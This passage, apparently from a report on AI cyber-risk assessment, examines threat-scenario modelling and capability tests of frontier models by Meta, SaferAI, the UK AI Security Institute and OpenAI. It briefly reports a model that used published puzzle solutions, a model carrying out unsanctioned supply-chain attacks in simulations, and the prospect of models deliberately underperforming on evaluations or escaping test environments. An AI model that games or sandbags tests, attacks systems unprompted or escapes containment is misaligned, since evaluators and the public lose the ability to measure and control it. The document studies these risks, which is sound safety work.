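| Delivery (getting the attack to the target) | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control (directing the captured machines) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

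One attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, accounts for most of the $525,000. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives falls to $16,500 and its share to 11%. The survey covers only thirteen attacks, so a different choice of cases could easily have changed the order of the stages.

Using a Google specialist as the yardstick makes the estimates comparable, but it identifies the stages where AI would save a professional the most work, and our five amateurs may get stuck at different ones. Gaining administrator access might take a professional two days, a small share of the total work, and be impossible for the amateurs. Since most frameworks concentrate on people with little skill, a developer who tests only the stages that take a professional the most work could be measuring the wrong ones.

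For the tests, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that evaluates models. Because the challenges were unpublished, a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They chose challenges that matched the bottlenecks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, evading detection, or attacking a simulated network. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, given 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50, including one of the twelve hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes hiding an intrusion, but in only 6.25% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities.

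Those scores are out of date. The team concluded in early 2025 that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but OpenAI has since rated one of its own models as Critical. The team also found that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evasion, reconnaissance and keeping access to compromised systems, and this conclusion has held up better.

The last step of the plan was to calculate a "cost differential score", showing how much a model could reduce the cost of an attack. The study contains solve rates and a chart of potential savings by stage, but no such score for Gemini. A developer can therefore learn from it which puzzles the model solved, but not how much cheaper a real attack would become.

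Google DeepMind (2025) described the evaluation in its announcement as the most comprehensive of its kind and as covering every phase of the attack chain. That coverage is valuable, but it does not show that the evaluation's seven kinds of attack are enough. For example, the evaluation has no separate attack chain for the months-long investment scam in Meta's catalogue.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

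*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) goes on to estimate how often attacks would succeed and what they would cost. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), describes the general method.

The team built its scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. It took the actors from an existing five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the top operations of the most capable states. It defined the targets by grouping the sectors that the American and British governments list as critical infrastructure. It started with the seven types of attack in the Google DeepMind study. Some of these, such as phishing, are usually only one step of an attack, so the team worked with security experts to define complete attacks, such as ransomware, data theft and industrial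 sabotage.

This produced far too many combinations. The researchers favoured those that had been common in the past, and dropped any that seemed unrealistic, that AI would barely help, or that nearly duplicated another. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from hobbyist phishing to espionage by a leading state. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers go after bigger victims. Because SaferAI began with Google DeepMind's list, any overlap between the two catalogues is weak evidence that either is complete.

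For each scenario, the researchers went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and generally kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. They then calculated:

*expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success*

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each tactic, assuming the attacker has succeeded at the earlier ones. The starting values came from published data and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and a security expert reviewed each model.

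To estimate what AI changes, the team ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, in which an experienced criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. A typical question was how likely the group would be to complete a given stage of the attack if it had a model that could solve a particular hacking challenge.

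The challenges came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For each of these 50 estimates, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their level of confidence in that range.

These answers let the researchers turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk. They find the hardest challenge a model can solve, look up the experts' estimates for that level of difficulty, and put them into the formula. They repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from each expert's range, which produces a distribution of risk estimates.

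The nine human experts could cover only the ransomware scenario, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight. It asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for estimates under each of five invented professional profiles, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low.

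*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers some support for simulated panels. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the known results. A high correlation shows that a panel can tell harder cases from easier ones. But halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, so this test cannot rule out the underestimate that Murray and colleagues found. Benchmark results also don't show how many criminals will attack or how much damage they will do.

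With the best models of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave much narrower ranges than those in the original data, which lowered the averages. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by hobbyists, but neither benchmark measures whether a model can write a persuasive email, so this result depends on the simulated experts' guess about how hacking skill relates to persuasion. Murray and colleagues suggest using their figures to compare risks and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

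### Four stages and a missing route

SaferAI's earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used a simpler scenario, with probabilities for three stages between the number of attempts and the damage. An invented example with four stages is enough to show how the arithmetic works and what happens when an analyst overlooks something.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack five hospital companies a year, and every successful attack costs the victim $2 million. A new model helps the groups with only one stage of an attack, gaining administrator rights.

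| Stage | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee into giving up a password | 50% | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's rights | 20% | 80% |
| Cross the network to the records and backups | 40% | 40% |
| Copy and encrypt the records | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 8% |

Without the model, 500 attempts lead to 10 successes and $20 million of harm a year. With it, they lead to 40 successes and $80 million of harm, so the analyst estimates that the model adds $60 million. If the model had perfected the deceptive email instead, the first stage's success rate would have risen from 50% to 100%, and the harm would only have doubled to $40 million. The stage with the lowest chance of success has the most room for improvement, so it can also be defined as the bottleneck, though it may not be the stage identified by Google DeepMind's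 measure of cost.

Suppose the analyst left out a second way in. The same model can find a flaw in the software that doctors use to log in from home, and a group that exploits it gets administrator rights directly. None of these groups could find such a flaw before, but with the model they succeed half the time. They try this route whenever the password route fails.

The password route gives attackers administrator's rights in 50% × 80% = 40% of attacks. The flaw works in half of the remaining 60%, which adds 30%, so they now get administrator's rights in 70% of attacks. The last two stages still both succeed 20% of the time, so 70% × 20% = 14% of attacks succeed overall. That means 70 successes and $140 million of harm a year, so the model has added $120 million, twice the analyst's estimate.

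The answer would still be off by half even if all four of the analyst's original probabilities were exactly right. Asking the experts for wider ranges would not reliably help, because their ranges would apply only to the route they had been shown.

A missing route can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the groups could already exploit the login flaw half the time without the model, they would have been causing $110 million of harm a year. The model would then add only $30 million, half the original estimate, because many groups that failed with the password were already getting in through the flaw. In this example, an incomplete scenario always understates the total harm, but it can overstate or understate the uplift.

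Murray and colleagues allow for alternative techniques within a tactic, such as different ways of getting in, but they acknowledge that they simplified their models by leaving out multiple attack paths.

### One scenario in depth

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied a single scenario more closely. A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another by itself, and they focused on worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a great many machines. They put the damage from WannaCry at about $1 billion and from NotPetya at about $10 billion, and thought that worse versions could plausibly have caused around $100 billion.

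Halstead and Righetti's evidence for the bottleneck is close to a natural experiment. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. By the end of June, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. This suggests that the hard part had been developing these "elite exploits", as Halstead and Righetti call them, which can take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything.

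I find this more persuasive than a cost survey for identifying a bottleneck, because the leak removed one obstacle and attacks followed. But it is only one episode, and states were behind the recent major worm attacks, so it doesn't show that amateurs could have overcome the other obstacles. Halstead and Righetti do have some evidence about amateurs. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were much easier to infect.

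To estimate the risk, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to imagine a test showing that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, and the second, in December and January, had 17.

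The researchers divided attackers into five classes and multiplied each class's capability by its willingness to attack to estimate its chance of attacking. Because several classes might attack in the same year, they calculated the chance of at least one attack by multiplying the chances that each class would *not* attack and subtracting the result from one. They then multiplied the chance of at least one attack by their own damage figure. On this calculation, the imagined test result would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm.

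Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if the capability became widely available. The two approaches therefore give results of a similar order of magnitude. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the assumptions, because the respondents had all read the same 16-page briefing. They still disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to attack and how capable the middle categories of attacker were.

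Their forecasts of when AI would reach this level already look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic has since developed Claude Mythos, which writes exploits far better than earlier models did. Halstead and Righetti don't claim that it met their standard, but they find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted model of that level would. Like many forecasters, they defend group estimates partly because individual errors tend to cancel out. But errors cancel only when people are wrong in different directions, and both groups seem to have guessed too late.

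More respondents would not necessarily fix this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 types of risk. It defined catastrophe by examples such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts put the likelihood of catastrophe from "weapons & cyberattacks" above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. That is a strong reason to take the area seriously, but the category combines two very different dangers, and the estimate does not describe the stages of an attack, so a developer could not derive a test from it.

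### New kinds of attack and the case for explicit numbers

Attack records include only what someone noticed. Google can see how people use Gemini but not how they use models on their own computers, and Anthropic's study of misuse covers only accounts it banned. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and Murray and colleagues say that reliable figures on failed attacks are particularly scarce.

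A more serious problem is that attacks only AI makes possible have no precedent. SaferAI removed hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, since hobbyists generally can't carry them out. But many frameworks are meant to identify models that would make amateurs capable of such attacks. Meta's "net new" criterion can favor including a scenario for the same reason SaferAI excluded this one, that the attackers generally can't carry it out.

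SaferAI's formula also has trouble with such cases. If no hobbyists attack uranium plants today, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. An expert would have to estimate the new number without any existing attackers to base it on. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

Other exclusions have a similar effect. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that use AI to change their own code after release. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios have human attackers, so none resembles the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

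The best argument for these methods is that critics can correct them. A critic who thinks the model in the hospital example would raise the second stage to 40% instead of 80% can change that number, and the estimated added harm falls from $60 million to $20 million. A framework's promise to prevent "significant" uplift can't be corrected this way because it contains no number to change.

In a discussion of SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter argued that researchers would get better estimates by describing the whole model to experts and asking them for the yearly risk directly. Jakub Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, conceded that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static and don't capture how things change after the first attack, but he was not confident that a coarser question would do better. Dividing a problem up can also compound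 errors. If experts overestimate each of four probabilities by a fifth, their estimate for the whole attack is more than double the correct figure. Halstead and Righetti's decision to ask both ways seems the most sensible response for now. They also say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to give the number of attackers its own parameter in their model.

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities to which analysts can easily add a missing route once someone has thought of it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for setting risk thresholds, but leaves open whether analysts should build one large network or several smaller ones. A larger network could include more routes but would require more estimates from experts, who are already hard to recruit.

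The network cannot supply the missing idea, so these methods still need something like Meta's workshops. They can make the workshops more useful by showing how much each suggestion changes the estimate. In the hospital example, the estimate of what the model adds would have doubled if one participant had mentioned the login software.

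## Tests of whether a model could carry out a scenario

After choosing its scenarios, a developer has to find out whether its model, with the access users will have, could carry them out in practice. This is called realizability. Developers test it with substitutes, ranging from automatically graded puzzles to trials with human recruits, because they can't have a model break into a working hospital. The most realistic substitutes tend to cost the most, so a developer usually starts with puzzles and goes further only if the model does well.

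### Five kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator gives the model hacking tools and a sealed-off computing environment. The puzzles in Cybench cover subjects including cryptography, websites and forensics. Each one tests a skill that an attacker might need at one stage of the hospital scenario, such as getting into a single badly configured server. But the challenge specifies exactly what to look for, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that real attackers often don't know this. Nobody defends the server, the model has no reason to hide, and there is no ransom to collect. A success may also not show skill, because solutions to many public puzzles are on the internet. For Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a model released in 2026, an AI reviewer checked every successful run for cheating and people checked the runs it flagged. The model had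 used published solutions on two puzzles, and Meta marked those runs as failures.

The next kind of test uses real software. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on flaws in open-source programs. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. In ExploitGym's 869 tasks, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack on widely used programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine or the core of Linux. These tests are much closer to Meta's zero-day scenario than puzzles are, but somebody else has already found the flaw. A developer can test this more directly by letting a model search current software for unknown flaws, but nobody knows how many there are to find, so a poor result is hard to interpret. Even with a working exploit, the group in the hospital scenario still has to use it on a particular hospital without being noticed.

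On a cyber range, the model has to connect the stages of an attack. It might find a password on one machine, work out hours later which other machine it opens, and continue from there to the patient records. Many models that are good at single tasks fail at this. A range can include software that raises alerts, which partly tests the model's stealth, but an automatic alert is a poor substitute for an administrator who becomes suspicious and changes all the passwords. Real networks also contain forgotten machines and odd configurations that the range's designer may not think to reproduce.

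In expert red-teaming, security specialists work directly with the model to look for dangerous abilities that standard tests miss. They can change their approach as they go. If the model is no help with stolen passwords, they can ask it to look for a flaw in the login software. They also know what defenders watch for, so they can judge whether a real security team would have caught the model. But their conclusion is a professional judgement, and a team with different habits might reach a different one.

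A controlled trial measures uplift most directly. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. For the hospital scenario, they could recruit amateurs to attack a copy of the hospital's network. But these volunteers would not be criminals, and they could not earn a ransom or go to prison for the attack.

Such trials also need many participants. If five of 50 amateurs succeed without the model and ten of 50 others succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 people in each group. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025 or 2026. Statements about how much a current model helps a human attacker are therefore based on tests of the model alone, expert opinion, or what attackers have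 been caught doing.

None of the five kinds of test usually covers the financial steps of a crime. A ransomware gang has to negotiate, collect the payment and launder it, and a scammer has to get the victim's savings past a bank's fraud checks. A developer would need a bank's cooperation to test this realistically.

### Meta's procedure

Meta says its first round of tests is designed to "validate the absence of risk". The tests are meant to identify models that are clearly too weak to pose a risk, so that specialists can concentrate on the rest.

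The evaluators first prepare the model according to how Meta plans to release it. For internal use, they test the base model. If outside developers will get access, they add tools and scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that lets it run commands and keep track of its progress. If people will be able to retrain the model, they also train it further on the relevant skills. The same model could therefore get a higher rating for an open release than for a closed service.

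The model then attempts the simple challenges without hints. Each involves a single target, minimal defences and only a few steps. Meta scores these challenges by pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the model scores 75% or more in any category, it is provisionally rated "high" and goes on to the harder tests. Otherwise, it is rated "moderate or lower".

Besides the attack on a defended network, the harder tests include automating a stage that Meta's threat modellers have identified as a bottleneck, and finding and exploiting serious flaws in a large body of real code. Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm a "high" rating:

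- Cyber 1 (break-ins): the model completes at least one realistic corporate network challenge from end to end, scored by pass@10, without setting off any alerts from standard defences.
- Cyber 2 (zero-days): Meta obtains working code for an agent that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software, where an attack could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

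Meta introduces these examples by saying that "high" requires "reliable and consistent success", but one success on one network in ten attempts is neither reliable nor consistent. The examples also leave out the bottleneck test. A model that fully automated the hardest stage of an attack but could not do the easy stages would meet neither example, even though criminals could do the easy stages themselves.

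Meta has no fixed test for Cyber 3, the fraud scenario, because it sets a separate test and threshold for each bottleneck that its experts find. This lets the experts keep up with fraudsters, but an outsider can't say in advance what result would lead Meta to rate a model "high".

The first escalation rule contradicts the rest of the procedure. Read literally, it requires the complex challenges for a model that scores *below* the threshold, but two rules later Meta says that such a model does not need realistic tests. The first rule is almost certainly a drafting error, because in practice Meta's evaluators moved on to the harder tests when a model passed the simple ones.

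### What ten attempts can show

If a model has the same chance *p* of solving a puzzle each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

*pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰*

Meta runs harder tests on a model once its pass@10, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts, reaches 75%. A model that succeeds in only 13% of attempts meets this threshold, because it fails ten times in a row with probability 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. The threshold is therefore stricter than it looks, which is sensible because an attacker can also try again.

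The calculation applies to one puzzle, or to several equally difficult ones, but real puzzles vary in difficulty. Suppose a category contains four puzzles, and the model always solves two of them and never solves the others. Its score is 50% whether it gets one attempt or ten, so it stays below the threshold despite reliably solving half the puzzles. Muse Spark also gained less from extra attempts than it would have if all the puzzles had been equally hard for it. It solved 65.4% of Cybench on a single attempt, which would imply a pass@10 of over 99.9% for equally hard puzzles, but its actual pass@10 was 79.0%.

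It is easy to read too much into a result of no successes. A model that succeeds in 26% of attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 26%. Twenty failures lower that limit to about 14%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success, which is easy to arrange for a short puzzle but very difficult for a network attack that takes a day per attempt.

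A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker has many targets. Suppose a model completes the hospital attack in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who runs the test ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A gang that uses the model once against each of 200 hospitals has an 87% chance of breaking into at least one, if the attempts are independent. The gang would do worse if early failures warned the other hospitals. Against a single hospital, it might get only one attempt if the hospital locks its accounts after the first failure.

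### How Meta applied the procedure to Muse Spark

Meta tested the first Muse Spark this way and then, in July, a more capable version. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives results for both, and the table shows those from before Meta added safeguards.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, one attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench, ten attempts | 79.0% | 97.0% |
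| Meta's collection of 198 puzzles, one attempt | 72.0% | 89.9% |
| CyberGym, one attempt | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| 40 single-skill attack tasks, solved at least once in 20 attempts | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios finished at least once in 20 attempts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate | "High" not ruled out |

The first model passed the simple stage, so Meta moved on to harder tests. These included CyScenarioBench, a private benchmark designed by the testing company Irregular, with ten attacks on networks of several machines. The model often managed the early reconnaissance and sometimes got into the first machine, but it never reached the final objective. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the model could carry out well-known techniques one at a time but could not consistently combine them.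 Meta rated the model's cyber risk as moderate.

Irregular and Meta ran the scenarios with different agents and found no significant difference, which makes poorly designed scaffolding a less likely explanation for the failures. Still, twenty failures on a single scenario are consistent with a success rate of up to 14%. Together, the ten scenarios give stronger evidence than any one alone that Muse Spark was generally poor at such attacks.

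Muse Spark 1.1 completed one scenario in one of its 20 attempts. If the evaluators had stopped after ten, they would have had an even chance of missing that success and recording another 0 out of 10. The model also gained a first foothold in six scenarios, compared with three for its predecessor. In four of the six it moved on to other machines or went further, which its predecessor had never done. Meta concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "high" level, and treated it as if it had.

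Muse Spark 1.1 may not have met either of Meta's example criteria. Meta does not say whether the one successful run set off any alerts, and evasion was the skill in which the new model had not improved. It succeeded in 47.8% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 48.4% for the first Muse Spark. It solved only 5 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, although a single working attack on popular software might satisfy the Cyber 2 example, depending on how serious the flaw was. Meta seems to have been cautious, which is sensible when a model has just begun to finish attacks that its predecessor could not.

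Companies use "high" for different levels of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, solved 216 of the ExploitGym tasks in two hours, about 43 times as many as Muse Spark 1.1. The two companies used different set-ups, so the ratio is rough, but the set-ups are unlikely to explain all of the gap.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 after adding safeguards and rated the remaining risk as "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives the same rating after safeguards to a version released between the first Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1. Meta rated the first Muse Spark moderate for cyber risk because the model was not capable enough to warrant a higher rating. It gave Muse Spark 1.1 its rating because it expects the model to refuse and its monitors to catch people who persist. Meta also says that prompts which get around a model's refusals remain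 an unsolved problem across the industry. If somebody stole the weights of both models, the rating for the first Muse Spark would still apply, but the rating for Muse Spark 1.1 would not.

The fraud scenario got the weakest test. The company Charlemagne Labs analysed the economics of scams for Meta and found that AI could help most with hacking and reconnaissance, rather than persuasion. Meta still tested persuasion, because it had no other measure of long conversations. In the test, the model tries to persuade a sceptical victim, played by a second model, to click a link or install software, and a third model grades the conversation. Neither report includes a test of whether a model can run thousands of false accounts or move stolen money, which Meta gives as examples of enabling capabilities for this scenario.

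The persuasion scores are also hard to compare. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above four models whose weights anyone can download, while Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1. Meta gives no score for the older model in the later report. The lower score is much more likely to come from a change in the test than from a collapse in persuasive skill.

### "The Last Ones"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a series of results on one cyber range, so readers can see how quickly models have improved on a fixed task. The range, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network. According to AISI, the attack has 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI typically runs each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that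 a model reads and writes) per run.

The model begins inside the network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the model has no passwords and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The range covers the steps of the hospital scenario at which the five amateurs failed, gaining an administrator's rights and crossing the network, but not the deceptive email that got them in.

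Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

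Ten runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. So the runs do not show that the newer Mythos is twice as good as the older one or as GPT-5.5. But even a single success shows that a model can complete the attack.

Long attacks also make small improvements look dramatic. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. A model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish only 3% of its runs. It would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish 30% of them, and about 98% to finish 60%. This is one reason a model can go from never completing a range to completing it often within a few months. It is also why a developer should look at how far the failed runs got, since a count of completed attacks would not distinguish a model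 stuck at step 3 from one stuck at step 30.

A model that anyone can download is more dangerous than a closed model with the same score, because its developer can't withdraw it. In July 2026 results, AISI found that the best open model on this range, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the gap of less than seven months persists, an open model could complete the range before the end of 2026, although a single comparison is weak evidence for a forecast.

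AISI describes the networks as small and undefended. A model that finishes "The Last Ones" can plan and carry out a long attack when nobody is trying to stop it, but the test doesn't measure whether it could get past the hospital's security team.

### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and several days of internal evaluations. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI published no test scores with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision had been.

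The definition of Critical makes it hard to establish whether a model qualifies. To qualify by the first route, a model must produce zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. To prove that it can, an evaluator would need access to a good sample of such systems, and the owners of power stations have little reason to give it. To prove the opposite, the evaluator would have to show that the model fails on nearly all such systems. It is easier to show that Astra is worryingly close to the threshold.

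Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI tightened the model's isolation, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also set up monitoring of the model's written reasoning during training and testing. The precautions apply to the tests too, because a model that can break into hardened systems may also be able to break out of its test environment.

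On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. A developer may give a model such a designation because it has seen the model do what the definition describes, or because it can't rule out that the model could. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold for the second reason, without direct evidence that they had. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, but people who read "Critical" as a measurement could overestimate what OpenAI has demonstrated, and later models with the same rating may be far more capable.

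The level describes what Astra is able to do, not what it will do unprompted. AISI reported at the end of September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What a failed test can rule out

According to OpenAI, some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. This is because the tests are easier than the scenario. A group that attacks the hospital has to gain administrator rights, so a model that can't help with that step can't make the scenario work by that path, but a model that can help may still fail at a later step.

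An example with invented numbers shows the asymmetry. Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could carry out the hospital attack. Suppose also that 95% of capable models would pass the puzzles, as would 50% of incapable ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises only to about 45%. If it fails, the chance falls to about 4%.

These numbers depend on a well-run test. Elicitation means using tools, prompts or further training to try to bring out the most a model can do. If the evaluator does this badly, a capable model might pass only half the time and an incapable one a quarter of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable would still be 22%, so the evaluator would have learned little, even though the score would look the same as a failing score from a well-run test.

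Meta's Cybench results show that the amount of output a model is allowed can change which model scores higher. Muse Spark 1.1 reasons for longer than the older model before it solves a puzzle. When Meta recalculated the scores as if each model had been allowed only a small amount of output, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 35.4% of the puzzles and the older model 42.5%. With a large allowance, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% and the older model 65.4%. An evaluator who used only the small allowance to save money would have concluded that Muse Spark 1.1 was the weaker model, although it is the more dangerous one.

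A model's score also depends on its scaffolding. Meta ran Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym with its own simple agent and measured a success rate of 72.2%, compared with the 66.6% that Anthropic had reported, though some of the difference may be chance. On the same benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded more often in runs where it used a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it executes, but it used one in fewer than one run in ten. It may have used a debugger in the runs where one was useful, or an attacker might get better results simply by telling it to use one.

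The most thorough form of elicitation is to train the model for the attack. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the company trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, to estimate what a determined attacker could get it to do. Even then it performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High level. This is much better evidence than a failure by the untrained model would have been. It still depends on whether OpenAI had rated o3 correctly, and training on capture-the-flag challenges may do little to bring out other skills, such as deceiving staff or avoiding detection.

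Even perfect elicitation can't help if the evaluator tests a step that attackers can skip, as they could by using the flaw in the doctors' login software. A failure at a very general task, such as keeping track of a long attack, is therefore more informative than a failure at one technique, because more attack routes depend on the general task. But a skilled criminal could take over some general tasks, such as planning the attack, and use the model only for the difficult parts. Muse Spark's failure to finish a range is therefore stronger evidence about amateurs than about professionals.

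A model could also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Calculations about repeated attempts would then no longer hold, because they assume that each attempt is an independent chance to succeed, and repeating a deliberate failure reveals nothing more about the model's ability. Meta says it takes this possibility into account, and its loss-of-control scenarios include a model that adapts its behaviour to evaluations. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1 on a test of situational awareness, up from 29.3 for the first version. This doesn't show that it held back on the cyber tests, almost all of which it did better on than the first version. But as models get better at recognising tests, evaluators will need other evidence that a failure is real, for example from training the model on the task and checking whether its score suddenly jumps.

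Finally, the result of a test that a model failed goes out of date. Once a model's weights are openly released, other people can keep building better scaffolding for it, so the developer's tests may understate what the same model can do a year later. New models are also improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. This estimate was based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what AISI allows on "The Last Ones". According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded the estimated trend, and the newest models are beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's tests.

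Cheap tests are becoming less useful as models improve. Muse Spark 1.1 solved nearly all of Cybench, and Meta now uses the benchmark to decide whether a model needs harder tests. Once every new model passes, this screening no longer saves work, and developers will have to rely on ranges, red teams and trials for each release. These tests have the fewest attempts, cost the most and have the least agreement about what counts as a pass. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough to decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

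## What risk theory and studies of analysts say about completeness

With better tests, a developer learns more about the scenarios in its catalogue but little about the ones it left out. Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to list the ways a reactor accident could happen and critics asked how they knew the list was complete.

### Risk as a list with a place for everything else

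Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

*R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N*

In the earlier ransomware example, one triplet would be an attack that starts with a stolen password, its 2% chance of success per attempt, and the $2 million in damage it would cause. An analyst who leaves out a scenario therefore leaves out part of the risk.

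Kaplan and Garrick add that risk depends on what the observer knows. In a case from Los Angeles, somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have thought it safe to reach in for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have seen the risk. A threat catalogue likewise describes the risk as its writers see it.

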